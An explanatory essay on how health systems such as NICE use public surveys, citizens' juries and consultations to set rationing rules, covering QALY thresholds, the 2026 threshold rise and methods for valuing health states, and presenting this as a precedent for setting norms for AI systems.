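# Public preference surveys in health care rationing as a precedent for AI norm-setting

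## What health systems ration and why they ask the public

Rationing health care means sharing out treatment when a health system cannot give every patient everything that would help. All health systems do it, whether by price, queue, a doctor's discretion or written rule. For about forty years, some have tried to base the written rules partly on what ordinary people say they would choose. Researchers have used surveys and discussion groups to ask the public, for example, whether a younger patient should come before an older one for a transplant, or whether a year of life is worth more money to someone who is dying.

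### Two kinds of scarcity

Health systems ration some treatments because money is limited and others because supply is. A tax-funded service such as England's National Health Service (NHS) has an annual budget, and every new drug it buys uses up part of it. But a donated kidney can go to only one person, and in the worst week of an epidemic a hospital can't get more ventilators, whatever it is willing to pay.

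Deciding whether to fund a drug and deciding who gets a kidney or ventilator call for different rules. An agency that funds drugs makes a rule about a treatment. It can bargain over the price, and it never learns which patients go without other care as a result. A rule for kidneys or ventilators ranks people, and those ranked lower can be identified because they are on the same waiting list or in the next bed.

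Both involve an opportunity cost, which is the health that other patients lose when money or an organ goes to this one. The loss is easy to see with a kidney, but with a drug it is spread over the whole service, as a later cancer screening, a longer wait for surgery or a mental health clinic that never opens. *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) calls such losses "diffuse, invisible and politically silent". The patients who would gain from a new drug have charities and a manufacturer to speak for them, while most of those who would lose do not know they are affected.

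### Counting health in QALYs

Comparing a cancer drug with a hip operation requires a common unit, usually the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, or a longer period in worse health that counts as equal. QALYs are calculated by multiplying years of life by a quality score, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is equivalent to being dead. For example, five years at a score of 0.5 equal 2.5 QALYs.

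In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this arithmetic. Its appraisals of whether treatments are worth paying for are an example of health technology assessment. For the quality scores, patients describe their health on a questionnaire, the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A separate survey of the general public supplies the value of each state of health, and these values depend partly on the survey method.

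A report that NICE commissioned on public attitudes to severe illness gives a simple example. A new treatment costs £10,000 more than current care and raises a patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 1 for one year. The gain is half a QALY, so the price of a whole one is

£10,000 ÷ (0.5 × 1 year) = £20,000 per QALY.

NICE compares that figure with its cost-effectiveness threshold, the cost per QALY above which it normally declines to recommend a treatment. For more than two decades the threshold was £20,000 to £30,000, so the treatment in the example would have passed. The NHS in England is legally required to fund treatments that a NICE technology appraisal approves. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year.

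In principle the threshold should represent opportunity cost. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for some amount, paying more than that for a QALY from a new drug leaves patients as a whole worse off. According to Vallejo-Torres and colleagues, the £20,000 to £30,000 range came from the judgement of those who set up the system, at a time when nobody had the data to measure opportunity cost. Researchers have since estimated it by relating NHS spending to deaths and illness. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* reports one widely used estimate of 773 QALYs for every £10 million spent, or £12,936 per QALY. The government's health department uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. The exact number is debatable, but Vallejo-Torres and colleagues report that studies using different methods and data all put it well below £20,000.

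The £10,000 in the example buys half a QALY for the patient who gets the new treatment. Spent elsewhere in the NHS, at about £13,000 per QALY, it would have bought roughly 0.77 QALYs. So when the NHS funds a treatment that is good value under NICE's rule, other patients lose about a quarter of a QALY more than this patient gains.

### How the threshold rose in 2026

In April 2026, after a trade deal, the range rose to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY. Neither a new estimate of opportunity cost nor a public survey prompted the change.

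The UK government announced the deal on 1 December 2025 in a press release, *Landmark UK-US pharmaceuticals deal to safeguard medicines access and drive vital investment*. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) published the full text as *Arrangement Between the Government of the United States of America* (2026). The UK commits to raising the net price the NHS pays for new medicines by 25%, through the higher threshold and a more detailed version of the EQ-5D. In return, the United States will put no tariffs on British medicines until January 2029, provided that the major UK drug companies make pricing and tariff agreements with it.

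NICE had no duty to follow such a deal, and ministers had no power to compel it to, so the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) proposed giving ministers that power. DHSC's consultation document, *Changes to NICE regulations*, argues that the threshold reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments, that this is a matter of public policy rather than method, and that an elected government should weigh considerations such as industrial policy and economic growth. NICE (2026) agreed when the change took effect. Its chief executive said it is right for government to decide the level of spending in a tax-funded service.

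Those who gain are fairly easy to identify. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year. In September 2026 it approved Enhertu, a drug for advanced breast cancer (IBTimes UK, *NHS Approves Breast Cancer Drug Rejected Two Years Ago After Trump Deal*, 2026). The drug makers' trade association says 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, 2026).

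Who loses out is disputed. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, said that the government would not cut NHS services to pay for the drugs, and the department said the money would come from an increase it had already won in its budget. In The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE medicines thresholds*, Ed Wilson, a health economist at the University of Exeter, gave the standard reply that new money also has an opportunity cost, since it could have gone to waiting lists, where it would probably have bought more health. *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (Cross, Claxton and Hill, 2026) gives the largest estimate of the harm. According to BMJ Group's summary, it estimates that the deal will divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and lead to 229,000 extra deaths, unless the government adds funds to cover it. Those figures are for the whole deal, which also commits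 the UK to double the share of national income it spends on new medicines, so the threshold accounts for only part of the harm. The government has its own assessment of costs and benefits, but refused to release the details when the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, asked for them.

Industry argued separately for the rise on the grounds that inflation had eroded much of the value of a threshold fixed for so long. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues answer that the threshold is meant to measure how much health the NHS gets from its last pound, so it has to be estimated afresh rather than adjusted for inflation like a price. This seems right, but it applies equally to the old range, which nobody had estimated in the first place.

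### What the arithmetic leaves open

Even if everyone agreed on the threshold, a QALY total would measure only how much health a treatment produces, not who gets it. Ten people whose quality of life rises from 0.9 to 1 for a year gain one QALY between them, as does one person who would have died and instead lives a year in full health. Adding up QALYs treats these outcomes as equal, but many people do not think they are.

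An agency that decides only by adding up QALYs also takes a position on age and disability, even if it doesn't mean to. A kidney for a 30-year-old will usually yield more QALYs than one for a 70-year-old, because the younger patient has more years ahead. Extending the life of a person with a lasting disability yields fewer QALYs than extending the life of a person without one, if the disability lowers the quality score.

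NICE gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions. For ultra-rare diseases, it will pay £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, up to ten times the ordinary rate. Its reason for the higher rate is that medicines for very small groups of patients are hard to develop and test. Every such exception needs a justification because it takes money from other patients' treatment.

Clinical trials can establish how many months a drug adds, and accountants can establish what it costs, but neither kind of evidence can settle whether the young should come before the old. NICE calls the ethical part of its work social value judgement. Officials have to make these judgements in public and defend them to patients they have refused, so they have an obvious interest in being able to point to something other than their own opinions. The natural source is the views of the people who pay for the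 service and will one day need it. In 2022, NICE replaced a rule favouring life-extending treatment at the end of life with a broader one for severe illness, arguing in part that the evidence of public support was thin for the old rule and stronger for the new one.

### Three ways of asking

"Asking the public" covers three quite different instruments, and NICE or its parent department used all of them within about a year.

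A representative survey puts the same questions to a sample chosen to resemble the population. For example, NICE's new set of values for EQ-5D health states is based on the answers of 1,200 members of the public and replaces data from the 1990s, according to slides that NICE (2025) prepared for its stakeholders. If the sampling is good, a survey of that size can estimate the share of the population holding a view to within about three percentage points. The answers are usually first reactions from people who may never have thought about the matter before.

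In a citizens' jury, a small and varied group hears evidence, discusses a question and gives a reasoned answer. NICE's public dialogue on severity followed this format, though NICE does not use the name. Thirty people met in four workshops between July and September 2025, for a total of ten hours, and 23 of them attended every one. Very few had realised that the NHS gets no extra money when NICE approves a treatment. Learning this changed many minds, and a good number ended up wanting the extra weight for severe conditions used sparingly. They did not agree on whether to favour the young, or common diseases over rare ones. Thirty people are too few to show what share of the country holds any of these views, but the dialogue was useful for the reasons people gave and for showing which facts changed their minds.

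Some participants also suggested raising the standard threshold, while others, and sometimes the same people, worried about what other patients would lose. The organisers had presented the threshold only as background, and the government had not yet agreed to change it, so these comments were the closest the public came to being consulted on it.

In an open public comment process, anyone who chooses to can respond to a draft rule. DHSC's consultation on the ministerial power ran for five weeks and drew 203 complete responses. Of these, 80 came from people giving a professional view, 76 from organisations and only 47 from individuals speaking for themselves (DHSC, *Changes to NICE regulations*, 2026). About half of the organisations that gave their type were businesses. Fifty of the 76 organisations agreed that the power should cover all NICE guidance on health spending, while 36 of the 47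 individuals disagreed. The overall result, 53% against, therefore depends on who happened to respond.

Another question produced an ambiguous result. It asked whether the power should be limited to the threshold, and 57% disagreed, but some of them wanted ministers to have a wider power and a considerable number wanted them to have none. Only the written comments distinguished the two groups. The clearest result was that 76% opposed letting NICE skip consultation when it carries out a minister's direction. The government also went ahead with that. Public comment of this kind is good at revealing objections and affected interests, but a government doesn't have to treat it as a vote.

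### From what people think to what should be done

Even a perfect survey could not establish by itself what a health service should do. A finding that 70% of the population would treat younger patients first is descriptive, and the normative claim that the health service should do so requires a further premise. One possible premise is that a public service ought to do what most of the people who fund it want. Another is that a judgement many people share after careful thought is some evidence of what is fair. Both premises are arguable, and the first favours surveys while the second favours citizens' juries.

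In NICE's severity dialogue, most participants opposed giving extra weight to conditions that affect disadvantaged groups, because they thought everyone should be treated alike. A few younger participants from minority ethnic backgrounds thought this weighting was essential to fair care. A head count would decide against them, but the dispute is partly about whether a head count should decide the question, and a larger sample would not resolve that.

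A rule set without consulting the public needs a defence just as much as one that follows the polls. A rule that maximises QALYs rests on the premise that health is what matters and that it matters equally whoever has it. The 2026 threshold rests on the premise that elected ministers may trade some health for exports and investment.

Developers of AI systems now face the same task. An algorithm that ranks patients for an organ has to give some weight to age and some to urgency, and an assistant with millions of users has to behave in some particular way on questions where those users disagree. Better accuracy does not tell the developer which weights or which behaviour to choose, and some developers have turned to public opinion for help, as health agencies did before them. The health care work went through a series of steps that an AI developer would have to go through too:

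1. deciding what authority the public's answers will have;
2. choosing how to ask, since wording can change the answer;
3. asking about the hard cases, which in health care are age, severity and personal responsibility for illness;
4. letting people deliberate before they answer;
5. writing the rule, whether for a national drug budget or a kidney waiting list;
6. testing the rule against law and rights, as happened with ventilators during COVID-19.

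## Deciding what authority the public's answers will have

Suppose an agency asks the public whether it should pay extra for drugs that prolong the lives of dying patients, and 60% say yes. The agency could treat the answer as binding and pay extra. It could treat the answer as one input and weigh it against the health that other patients would lose. Or it could decide on other grounds and use the answer only to predict how people will react to the decision. The agency needs to choose among these options before it sees the results, because otherwise it could call the answer binding if it likes it and merely informative if it doesn't.

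The choice also affects how to design the survey. If the answers will be binding, the sample has to represent the population and the question has to match the rule exactly, including what other patients would lose under it. An agency that wants input also needs people's reasons, because it cannot weigh a percentage alone against an argument. An agency that only wants to know what people will accept can describe the rule it intends to adopt and ask how strongly they object.

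Gustavsson and Lindblom (2023) argue in *Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* that public support would not make a racist policy right, but that it is equally unreasonable for a democracy to treat public opinion as irrelevant. There are many positions between these extremes, and which one an agency should take depends partly on what it thinks health policy is meant to produce.

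### Welfarism and willingness to pay

Welfarism is the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on the utility of the people in it. Utility here measures how far people get what they prefer, and their preferences need not be selfish or aimed at pleasure. *Welfarism vs. extra-welfarism* (Brouwer, Culyer and colleagues, 2008) identifies four assumptions behind the economics built on this view: people choose what they prefer, they are the best judges of their own good, only outcomes matter, and outcomes are judged by utility alone.

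Economists in this tradition usually doubt that anyone can compare one person's utility with another's. They therefore start from the Pareto principle, which counts a change as an improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Almost no decision about a fixed health budget meets this test, because money spent on one patient's care is taken from another's. Economists usually substitute a hypothetical test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. They measure the gains and losses by what people would be willing to pay.

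Two people with the same back pain might both want the one available slot for surgery. One would pay £4,000 for it and the other, who earns far less, would pay £1,000. Surgery would relieve their pain equally, but the test favours the richer patient because it counts a pound the same whoever offers it. Economists can correct for income, but according to Rogowski and John's *Preferences as fairness judgments* (2024), they rarely do, and the correction is itself an ethical judgement. Amartya Sen, whom Brouwer and colleagues quote, made the more basic complaint that an economy can satisfy the Pareto principle and still be "perfectly disgusting", with some people in misery and others in luxury.

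Under welfarism, members of the public have authority mainly as consumers. Someone who believes that donated kidneys should go to children first can affect the result only to the extent that she would pay to see it happen.

### Extra-welfarism and the choice of weights

Extra-welfarists judge policies by health and other chosen outcomes as well as by utility. The idea owes much to Sen, who argued that what matters is people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The health economist Anthony Culyer extended this to characteristics such as being out of pain, mobile or free to choose, which he meant to supplement utility. In practice, health economists have mostly used health as the only outcome and measured it in QALYs.

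A simple extra-welfarist calculation looks like this:

total value = (w₁ × q₁) + (w₂ × q₂) + …

Here q is the number of QALYs a group of patients gains and w is the weight given to each one. An ordinary QALY count sets every weight to 1. Suppose the same money would buy ten QALYs for one group or eight for another that is worse off. With equal weights, the first group gets the money. Any weight above 1.25 on the worse-off group's QALYs reverses the decision, since 8 × 1.25 = 10.

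Somebody has to decide which outcomes belong in the sum, how to score the states of health behind each q, and what each w should be. Brouwer and colleagues don't think economists are equipped to make these judgements. The candidates they name include officials, experts, a committee, a sample of the public and a citizens' jury. This gives the public a role that willingness to pay does not. People can say how they would share health among strangers, their answers can count equally whatever their incomes, and they can be a legitimate source of values even for a treatment they will never need.

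In one variant, an accountable decision-maker sets the weights. Robert Sugden and Alan Williams proposed this in a 1978 textbook on cost-benefit analysis, in which the official responsible for the choice supplies the values and the analyst works out what follows from them. According to Brouwer and colleagues, such officials act as the public's agents but may do what they think they ought to do, even where the public would choose differently. They can overrule a survey they disagree with and answer for that later. Brouwer and colleagues accept that extra-welfarism may be "inherently paternalistic". The 2026 rise in NICE's threshold came close to this model, since ministers weighed exports and investment against health without polling anyone.

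Welfarists have a stronger objection than the charge of paternalism. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 that any method that counts something besides utility will in some case rank an option above one that everyone prefers. Brouwer and colleagues reply that this treats extra-welfarism too narrowly, as welfarism with one more item in the sum, but that does not really address the objection. Their paper also contains a better answer, which is that preferences are sometimes a poor guide. They quote the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that people who learn to smile through adversity still have a claim to compensation.

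A different criticism, from inside the field, comes from *Maximisation in extra-welfarism*, which argues that in practice extra-welfarism has narrowed to maximising health alone. Where that is true, every weight stays at 1 and the public supplies only the quality scores.

### Arguments over a public say

Extra-welfarism allows an agency to use the public's views, but the agency still needs a reason to prefer them to a committee's. The most familiar reason is that taxpayers fund the service and should decide what it buys. This works better as an argument about citizenship, in which everyone has an equal claim to be heard because contributions are compulsory and the rules apply to everyone. If people's say depended on how much they paid, the biggest taxpayers would have the most, which few of the argument's supporters would accept.

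Another reason is legitimacy. Gustavsson and Lindblom borrow the philosopher John Rawls's requirement that a principle of justice be stable, meaning that it can generate its own voluntary support over time. If too few people accept a rationing principle, citizens may become less willing to pay tax and clinicians less willing to work in the health service. This is a good reason to find out what people will accept, but an agency could do that by testing reactions to a rule it wrote alone.

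The argument from local knowledge requires more of an agency. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021) treats public values as those of a particular society at a particular time, which suggests that an agency cannot simply import them from abroad or from a philosophy book. People in different circumstances also notice different things. Gustavsson and Lindblom cite the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's work on the abolition of slavery, which shows how hard it is for people to correct their own biases without hearing from those in other social positions. If an agency wants ideas it has not already had, interviews will serve it better than a questionnaire with a fixed list of answers.

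Critics object that the public doesn't know the facts. When Baker and colleagues studied views on expensive drugs for terminally ill patients, the most common viewpoint took no account of the limited budget. Some people will give opinions on policies that don't exist. The natural response is to give people the facts and time to think. Gustavsson and Lindblom report that after a weekend of briefing and discussion in a deliberative poll, people are better informed and their views stop fluctuating at random. But only small numbers take part, and not everyone can spare a weekend.

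Critics also find the answers incoherent. In a person trade-off question, respondents say how many patients of one kind must be treated to equal treating a given number of another kind. If curing one patient of illness A is worth curing ten of B, and curing one of B is worth curing five of C, then curing one of A should be worth curing 50 of C. Rogowski and John report that people's answers have failed this kind of test. They suggest that respondents may have been thinking about equal chances or equal entitlement to treatment rather than adding up benefits.

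Survey answers that seem inconsistent can reflect a principle. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve give the example of Jack, who has an even chance of developing a slight impairment or a very severe one and must take one of two preventive drugs before he knows which impairment he will develop. One drug would prevent the slight impairment entirely, and the other would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one. Survey respondents are roughly indifferent between the drugs. But when half of a group will develop the slight impairment, the other half will develop the very severe one, and only one half can be treated, most respondents would treat those facing the very severe impairment. The possible gains are the same in both cases, so an analyst who only adds up health would see a contradiction. Otsuka and Voorhoeve conclude that people care whether someone is worse off than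 someone else, a concern that does not arise when Jack is the only patient.

Gustavsson and Lindblom would filter out judgements best explained by prejudice or self-interest, and those made without the relevant information. Rogowski and John point out that this is difficult, because nobody can readily observe what people would prefer if they were fully informed and in the right state of mind, and deciding which preferences to discard is itself an ethical judgement. An agency that filters the public's answers can't claim to be simply following the public, because it is using those answers as an input to its own decision. The risk of prejudice seems a sufficient reason to treat raw survey results only as an input.

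### Hausman's critique

Economists usually value states of health by asking which ones people prefer. The philosopher Daniel Hausman doubts that preferences are the right thing to measure, even when people are well informed and consistent. He writes in *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (2012) that these preferences do not always match what is best for people, or even what people judge to be best for themselves.

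Hausman also rejects the view that health matters only for its effect on well-being. Many people with paraplegia adapt and live excellent lives. If well-being were the only measure, a health service would have to say either that paraplegia is not a significant disability for them or, falsely, that their lives cannot be excellent. Hausman avoids this dilemma by counting freedom and opportunity separately, because paraplegia prevents people from doing some things however content they become.

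In *Valuing health*, Hausman (2010) proposes using public values of health states instead of private ones. A private value depends on a person's own goals, so a damaged hand is worse for a pianist than for a singer, while the public value depends on how far the condition restricts the whole range of important activities open to people in a society. On this view, the average of many private answers means little. Rogowski and John report that Hausman would rather have groups discuss and rank health conditions and give their reasons. *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life* describes a pilot of such discussions.

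Hausman therefore keeps a role for citizens while changing the question they answer. But someone has to say which activities are important, and people disagree about that for some of the same reasons they disagree about health.

### Should patients or the public score states of health?

A related problem is that the quality scores in a QALY can come from people who live with a condition or from people who imagine it. NICE uses the general public's answers about health states described to them. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency prefers ratings by people who have the condition.

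Using the public's scores instead of patients' can make cures look more worthwhile and life-extending treatments less so. Suppose patients score a condition at 0.7 and the public scores it at 0.5, where full health is 1. A cure that restores full health for a year gains 0.3 QALYs on the patients' score and 0.5 on the public's. A drug that keeps someone alive for a year with the same condition gains 0.7 on the patients' score and 0.5 on the public's.

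Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues (2020), in *Whom should we ask?*, reviewed the arguments in 82 articles. Those who favour asking patients say that patients know what the condition is like, while healthy people focus on what they would lose and don't foresee how they would adapt. Those who favour asking the public reply that some adaptation should not count, such as when a patient lowers her expectations or forgets what full health was like. Learning new skills, by contrast, is a real improvement in a person's life.

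Some writers also worry that patients will exaggerate to attract funding. Helgesson and colleagues find little sign of this, since patients often rate their health higher than the public does, which makes a cure look less valuable. They set aside the taxpayer argument because it concerns who should decide policy, while they are asking who can best judge how good or bad a condition is. They favour patients, mainly because patients are better informed, though they do not regard the question as settled.

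Their distinction is useful because an agency could ask patients how bad a condition is and still let the public decide how much priority to give it. The two questions are harder to separate in practice, since a quality score weighs health against length of life and so contains a value judgement as well as a report of experience. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* describes a compromise in which a large sample of the general public can rate its own current health, so that the scores rest on experience but don't come only from patients with one disease.

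Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, ran six focus groups with 30 British adults, many of whom did not want the authority that NICE's method gives the public. Participants were generally surprised that funding decisions rely on people imagining illnesses, and one compared this to asking someone who has never driven a Porsche how it handles. Many wanted to give priority to patients' answers, and others suggested combining the answers of patients, carers and the public.

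The researchers had first shown the participants data in which the public overestimated the effects of physical problems and underestimated those of mental ones, so the discussion did not start from a neutral point. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who defends public scores on the ground that the public should decide, because if these participants are typical, the public would want patients to do much of the scoring.

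### Empirical ethics

Jeff Richardson and John McKie, of Monash University in Australia, proposed a way to use public opinion without simply following it. Richardson had already criticised his own discipline in a 2002 chapter, *The poverty of ethical analyses in economics and the unwarranted disregard of evidence*.

Their method, which they called empirical ethics, uses survey results and ethical argument to correct each other. If people said that patients with jobs should come first, an ethicist might point out that this would put carers and pensioners last. The researchers would then explain this consequence to people and ask again.

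The method resembles what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person moves between judgements about cases and general principles, revising either until they fit. Gustavsson and Lindblom include both public values and moral theory in this process. They are wary of the more modest proposal that officials should consult public opinion only to break a tie between equally good options. This would count public values twice if they had already helped to produce the tie. It would also be odd to consult people only about ties if the reason for consulting them is democratic.

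Hausman calls empirical ethics "very much a counsel of despair", adopted by economists whose theory of welfare gives them no way to compare one person's gains with another's. The criticism fits those who would take moral answers straight from a poll, but it is less fair to Richardson and McKie, whose method includes an ethical test. The weakness of their method is that whoever decides which answers fail the test can overrule the public. Asking the public again limits that power only if the researchers are willing to accept an answer they have argued against.

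### Accountability for reasonableness

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, start from the persistence of disagreement. Their framework, accountability for reasonableness, rests on the premise that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on principles (*Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets this out). A process has to meet four conditions:

- **Relevance:** decisions rest on reasons that fair-minded people can accept as relevant.
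- **Publicity:** the decisions and the reasons for them are open to everyone.
- **Appeals:** people can challenge a decision, and the agency can revise it.
- **Enforcement:** some form of regulation makes sure that the other conditions hold.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* defines fair-minded people as those who seek terms of cooperation that they can justify to one another.

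A process that meets these conditions makes a decision legitimate, but the decision may still be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a fair trial, where someone can accept an acquittal as legitimate while believing that the defendant is guilty. Likewise, a patient who loses an appeal for a drug may think the agency is mistaken and still accept its authority to decide.

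Survey results are not binding under this framework. An agency can use them to learn which reasons people find relevant, but a majority preference adds little without a reason behind it. The same standard applies to ministers, and the British government's refusal to release its assessment of the 2026 drug deal is hard to reconcile with the publicity condition.

It is harder to say whether its reasons for raising the threshold were relevant, since fair-minded people could disagree about letting exports influence a health budget. *The ethical canary* reports that critics find the relevance condition vague and say that applying it brings back the moral questions the process was supposed to avoid. People also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. The framework seems good at exposing secret or arbitrary decisions, but it is much less help in choosing between two openly argued ones.

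Rogowski and John take a similar approach but give surveys a more specific role. They treat a rationing rule as a contract among everyone it covers, so they seek a rule that all could agree to rather than one that maximises a total. Representatives of the affected groups would deliberate and propose weights, which researchers would then check with a survey. The survey would ask what people consider fair, which may differ from what they want for themselves. For example, an adult without children might benefit more from free yoga classes but still think that children with severe hereditary diseases should come first.

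### Counting, coherence and consensus

An agency will have to deal with disagreement among the public's answers, whatever authority it gives them. Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways to do this, each associated with a different discipline. Economists tend to add up or average preferences. Ethicists look for coherence, meaning views that are consistent and well argued. Political scientists who favour deliberation look for consensus, or at least common ground.

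Neither popularity, coherence nor consensus is enough on its own. In the study of drugs for terminally ill patients, support split about evenly between two viewpoints, with roughly 10% behind a third, so counting gave no clear winner. The most popular view was also flawed because it ignored the budget. Coherence cannot decide between two opposed views that are both coherent, and a group can reach consensus on a view that does not withstand criticism.

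Baker and colleagues propose asking the same people about principles, policies and patients. A researcher might ask whether the health service should aim for the most health overall, whether it should have a special fund for cancer drugs, and which of two groups of patients it should treat if it cannot treat both. If someone endorses maximising health but also supports the cancer fund and chooses the group with less to gain, their answers are inconsistent, and an interviewer can ask why.

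The same design can also reveal agreement that a single question would miss. Baker and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorised agreements, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One person may oppose a special fund because the money would buy more health elsewhere, and another because it treats cancer patients better than everyone else. An agency can act on their shared opposition even if they never agree on a principle.

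Such studies take longer and cost more than an ordinary survey, and Baker and colleagues would reserve them for the most contested questions. They also accept that the results might only reveal a more complicated disagreement. If the most coherent view is not the most widely shared, they offer no rule for choosing between the two and leave that judgement to the decision-makers.

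## Choosing how to ask, and how wording changes the answer

After an agency decides how much authority to give the public's answers, it has to choose what to ask. Most methods are stated preference studies, in which researchers infer what people value from their choices between hypothetical options. The choices may concern the respondent's own health or how a health service should treat strangers. People often answer these two kinds of question differently, so an agency cannot assume that one can replace the other.

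### Questions about a person's own health

*Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (Schneider, 2024) lists time trade-off, standard gamble and discrete choice experiments as the most common ways to value health states.

In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health instead, and varies its length until the respondent finds the two lives equally good. Someone who is indifferent between ten years in the described state and seven in full health gives the state a value of 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

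This doesn't work for a state that the respondent considers worse than being dead, because they would rather have no years than ten years in it. The composite version of the method handles such states by adding ten years of full health before the ten years of illness. If a respondent thinks this 20-year life is as good as four years in full health, the illness has a value of (4 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.6.

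In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living in the described state for certain and having a treatment that will either restore full health or kill immediately. If she is indifferent when the chance of success is 80%, the state has a value of 0.8.

Both methods produce the scores that QALYs require, but the standard gamble also measures people's attitude to risk, and the time trade-off also measures how much they care about distant years. In a standard gamble, a cautious person might refuse any treatment with more than a 5% risk of death and so give 0.95 to a state she finds quite unpleasant. The method therefore suits decisions that involve a risk of death, such as whether to have major surgery. The time trade-off avoids the gamble and is the more natural choice for long-term illness.

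Neither method reveals who a respondent thinks should be treated first. She has said only how bad a condition would be for her.

### Questions about other people's health

In a person trade-off, researchers ask respondents directly about priority between groups of patients. They can ask how many patients in one group would be equivalent to a given number in the other. Or they can first ask which of two equally large groups should come first, then enlarge the other group until the respondent is indifferent.

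Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a respondent thinks treating 100 patients of type A is exactly as good as treating 50 of type B. Each type B patient then has a weight of 100 ÷ 50 = 2. Five respondents might answer as follows:

| Respondent | Type B patients equal to 100 of type A | Weight of one type B patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 2 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 100 |

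The median weight is 2 and the mean is 21.8. Averaging the patient numbers first gives 45.2 patients, or a weight of 2.2. If the fifth respondent had said that no number of type A patients could outweigh one of type B, the mean would be infinite and the median would still be 2. Choosing between the mean and the median is partly an ethical decision about how much strength of feeling should count, because the mean lets one person set the policy and the median ignores how strongly that person feels.

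A person trade-off suits an agency that needs one weight for one difference between patients. When several features matter at once, a discrete choice experiment is more practical. Respondents choose repeatedly between pairs of patients or programmes whose features vary, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature contributed to the choices. Suppose that the model gives this result, again with invented numbers:

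priority = (0.10 × years of life gained) − (0.02 × patient's age)

Dividing 0.02 by 0.10 gives 0.2, so each extra year of age cancels out 0.2 of a year gained. A 50-year-old is 20 years older than a 30-year-old, so they need to gain 20 × 0.2 = 4 more years to have equal priority. If the 30-year-old would gain five years, the 50-year-old would have to gain nine. If the 50-year-old would gain only eight, the standard model predicts that about 52% of respondents would choose the 30-year-old.

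This exchange rate may not describe anyone in the sample. If half the respondents ignored age and the other half cared about it a great deal, the simplest model would still yield a moderate concern for age. The rate is also reliable only within the range of ages and benefits respondents saw.

In a budget allocation task, respondents divide a fixed sum between two programmes instead of choosing one. This suits decisions where the agency can partly fund both, and it shows how strongly people prefer one. In willingness-to-pay surveys, people state how much they would pay for a health benefit to themselves or others. Because the answers are in pounds, they suit comparisons between health and other public spending, but rich people can offer more, an old objection to welfarism. The American kidney programme used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns paired comparisons of criteria into weights.

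### How interview answers reach drug decisions

On 27 August 2026, NICE announced that it would adopt new EQ-5D scores, which are based on time trade-off interviews with 1,200 people. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), a commentary for the drug makers' trade association, gives the date. The scores come from the UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L, a formula that converts patients' answers to the questionnaire into a single score. In this version of the questionnaire, patients rate each of five areas of health at one of five levels.

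Five areas with five levels each make 3,125 possible states of health, far too many to ask about. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) describes how the research team asked about 102 of them and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, a summary by ISPOR, the professional society for health economics research, reports that each person valued ten states. Each state received an average of about 118 answers in the interviews. Participants could look at the ranking their answers implied and mark any answers they would reconsider, and the team left those out.

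NICE argued that the population, health care and public awareness of health had all changed since researchers collected the previous values in the 1990s. Anxiety, depression and difficulty with usual activities now lower a score by relatively more than they did. But the change in the spread of scores affects drug decisions more. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, report that the average score across all possible health states rose from 0.137 to 0.322, while the lowest possible score hardly moved. When they converted the scores in past appraisals, nearly all rose, and the lowest rose most, which narrowed the gap between being ill and being well.

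Suppose, for example, that a patient's health scores 0.5 without treatment and 0.8 with it under the old values, and 0.65 and 0.85 under the new ones. A drug that improves her health for a year would gain 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.3, so at the same price its cost per QALY would rise by half. A drug that gives her an extra year of life at the higher level would gain 0.85 QALYs instead of 0.8, so its cost per QALY would fall by about 6%.

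Biz and colleagues recalculated 39 past NICE decisions in this way. For the 17 cancer decisions, the median cost per QALY fell by 12%. For the 11 decisions on drugs that relieve conditions such as migraine and psoriasis without extending life, the median QALY gain fell by 37% and the cost per QALY rose by 59%. Of the remaining 11 decisions, on drugs that extend life in conditions other than cancer, seven became better value and four became worse.

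NICE cautions that the 59% rise comes from a small sample and from drugs whose QALY gains were already tiny. It expects little harm to patients' access, because even a small price cut could make up the difference, but the trade association warns that patients could lose some medicines. In its consultation, NICE proposed to use the new values only in evaluations that start after it publishes its updated manuals, and not to reopen old decisions solely because the values had changed.

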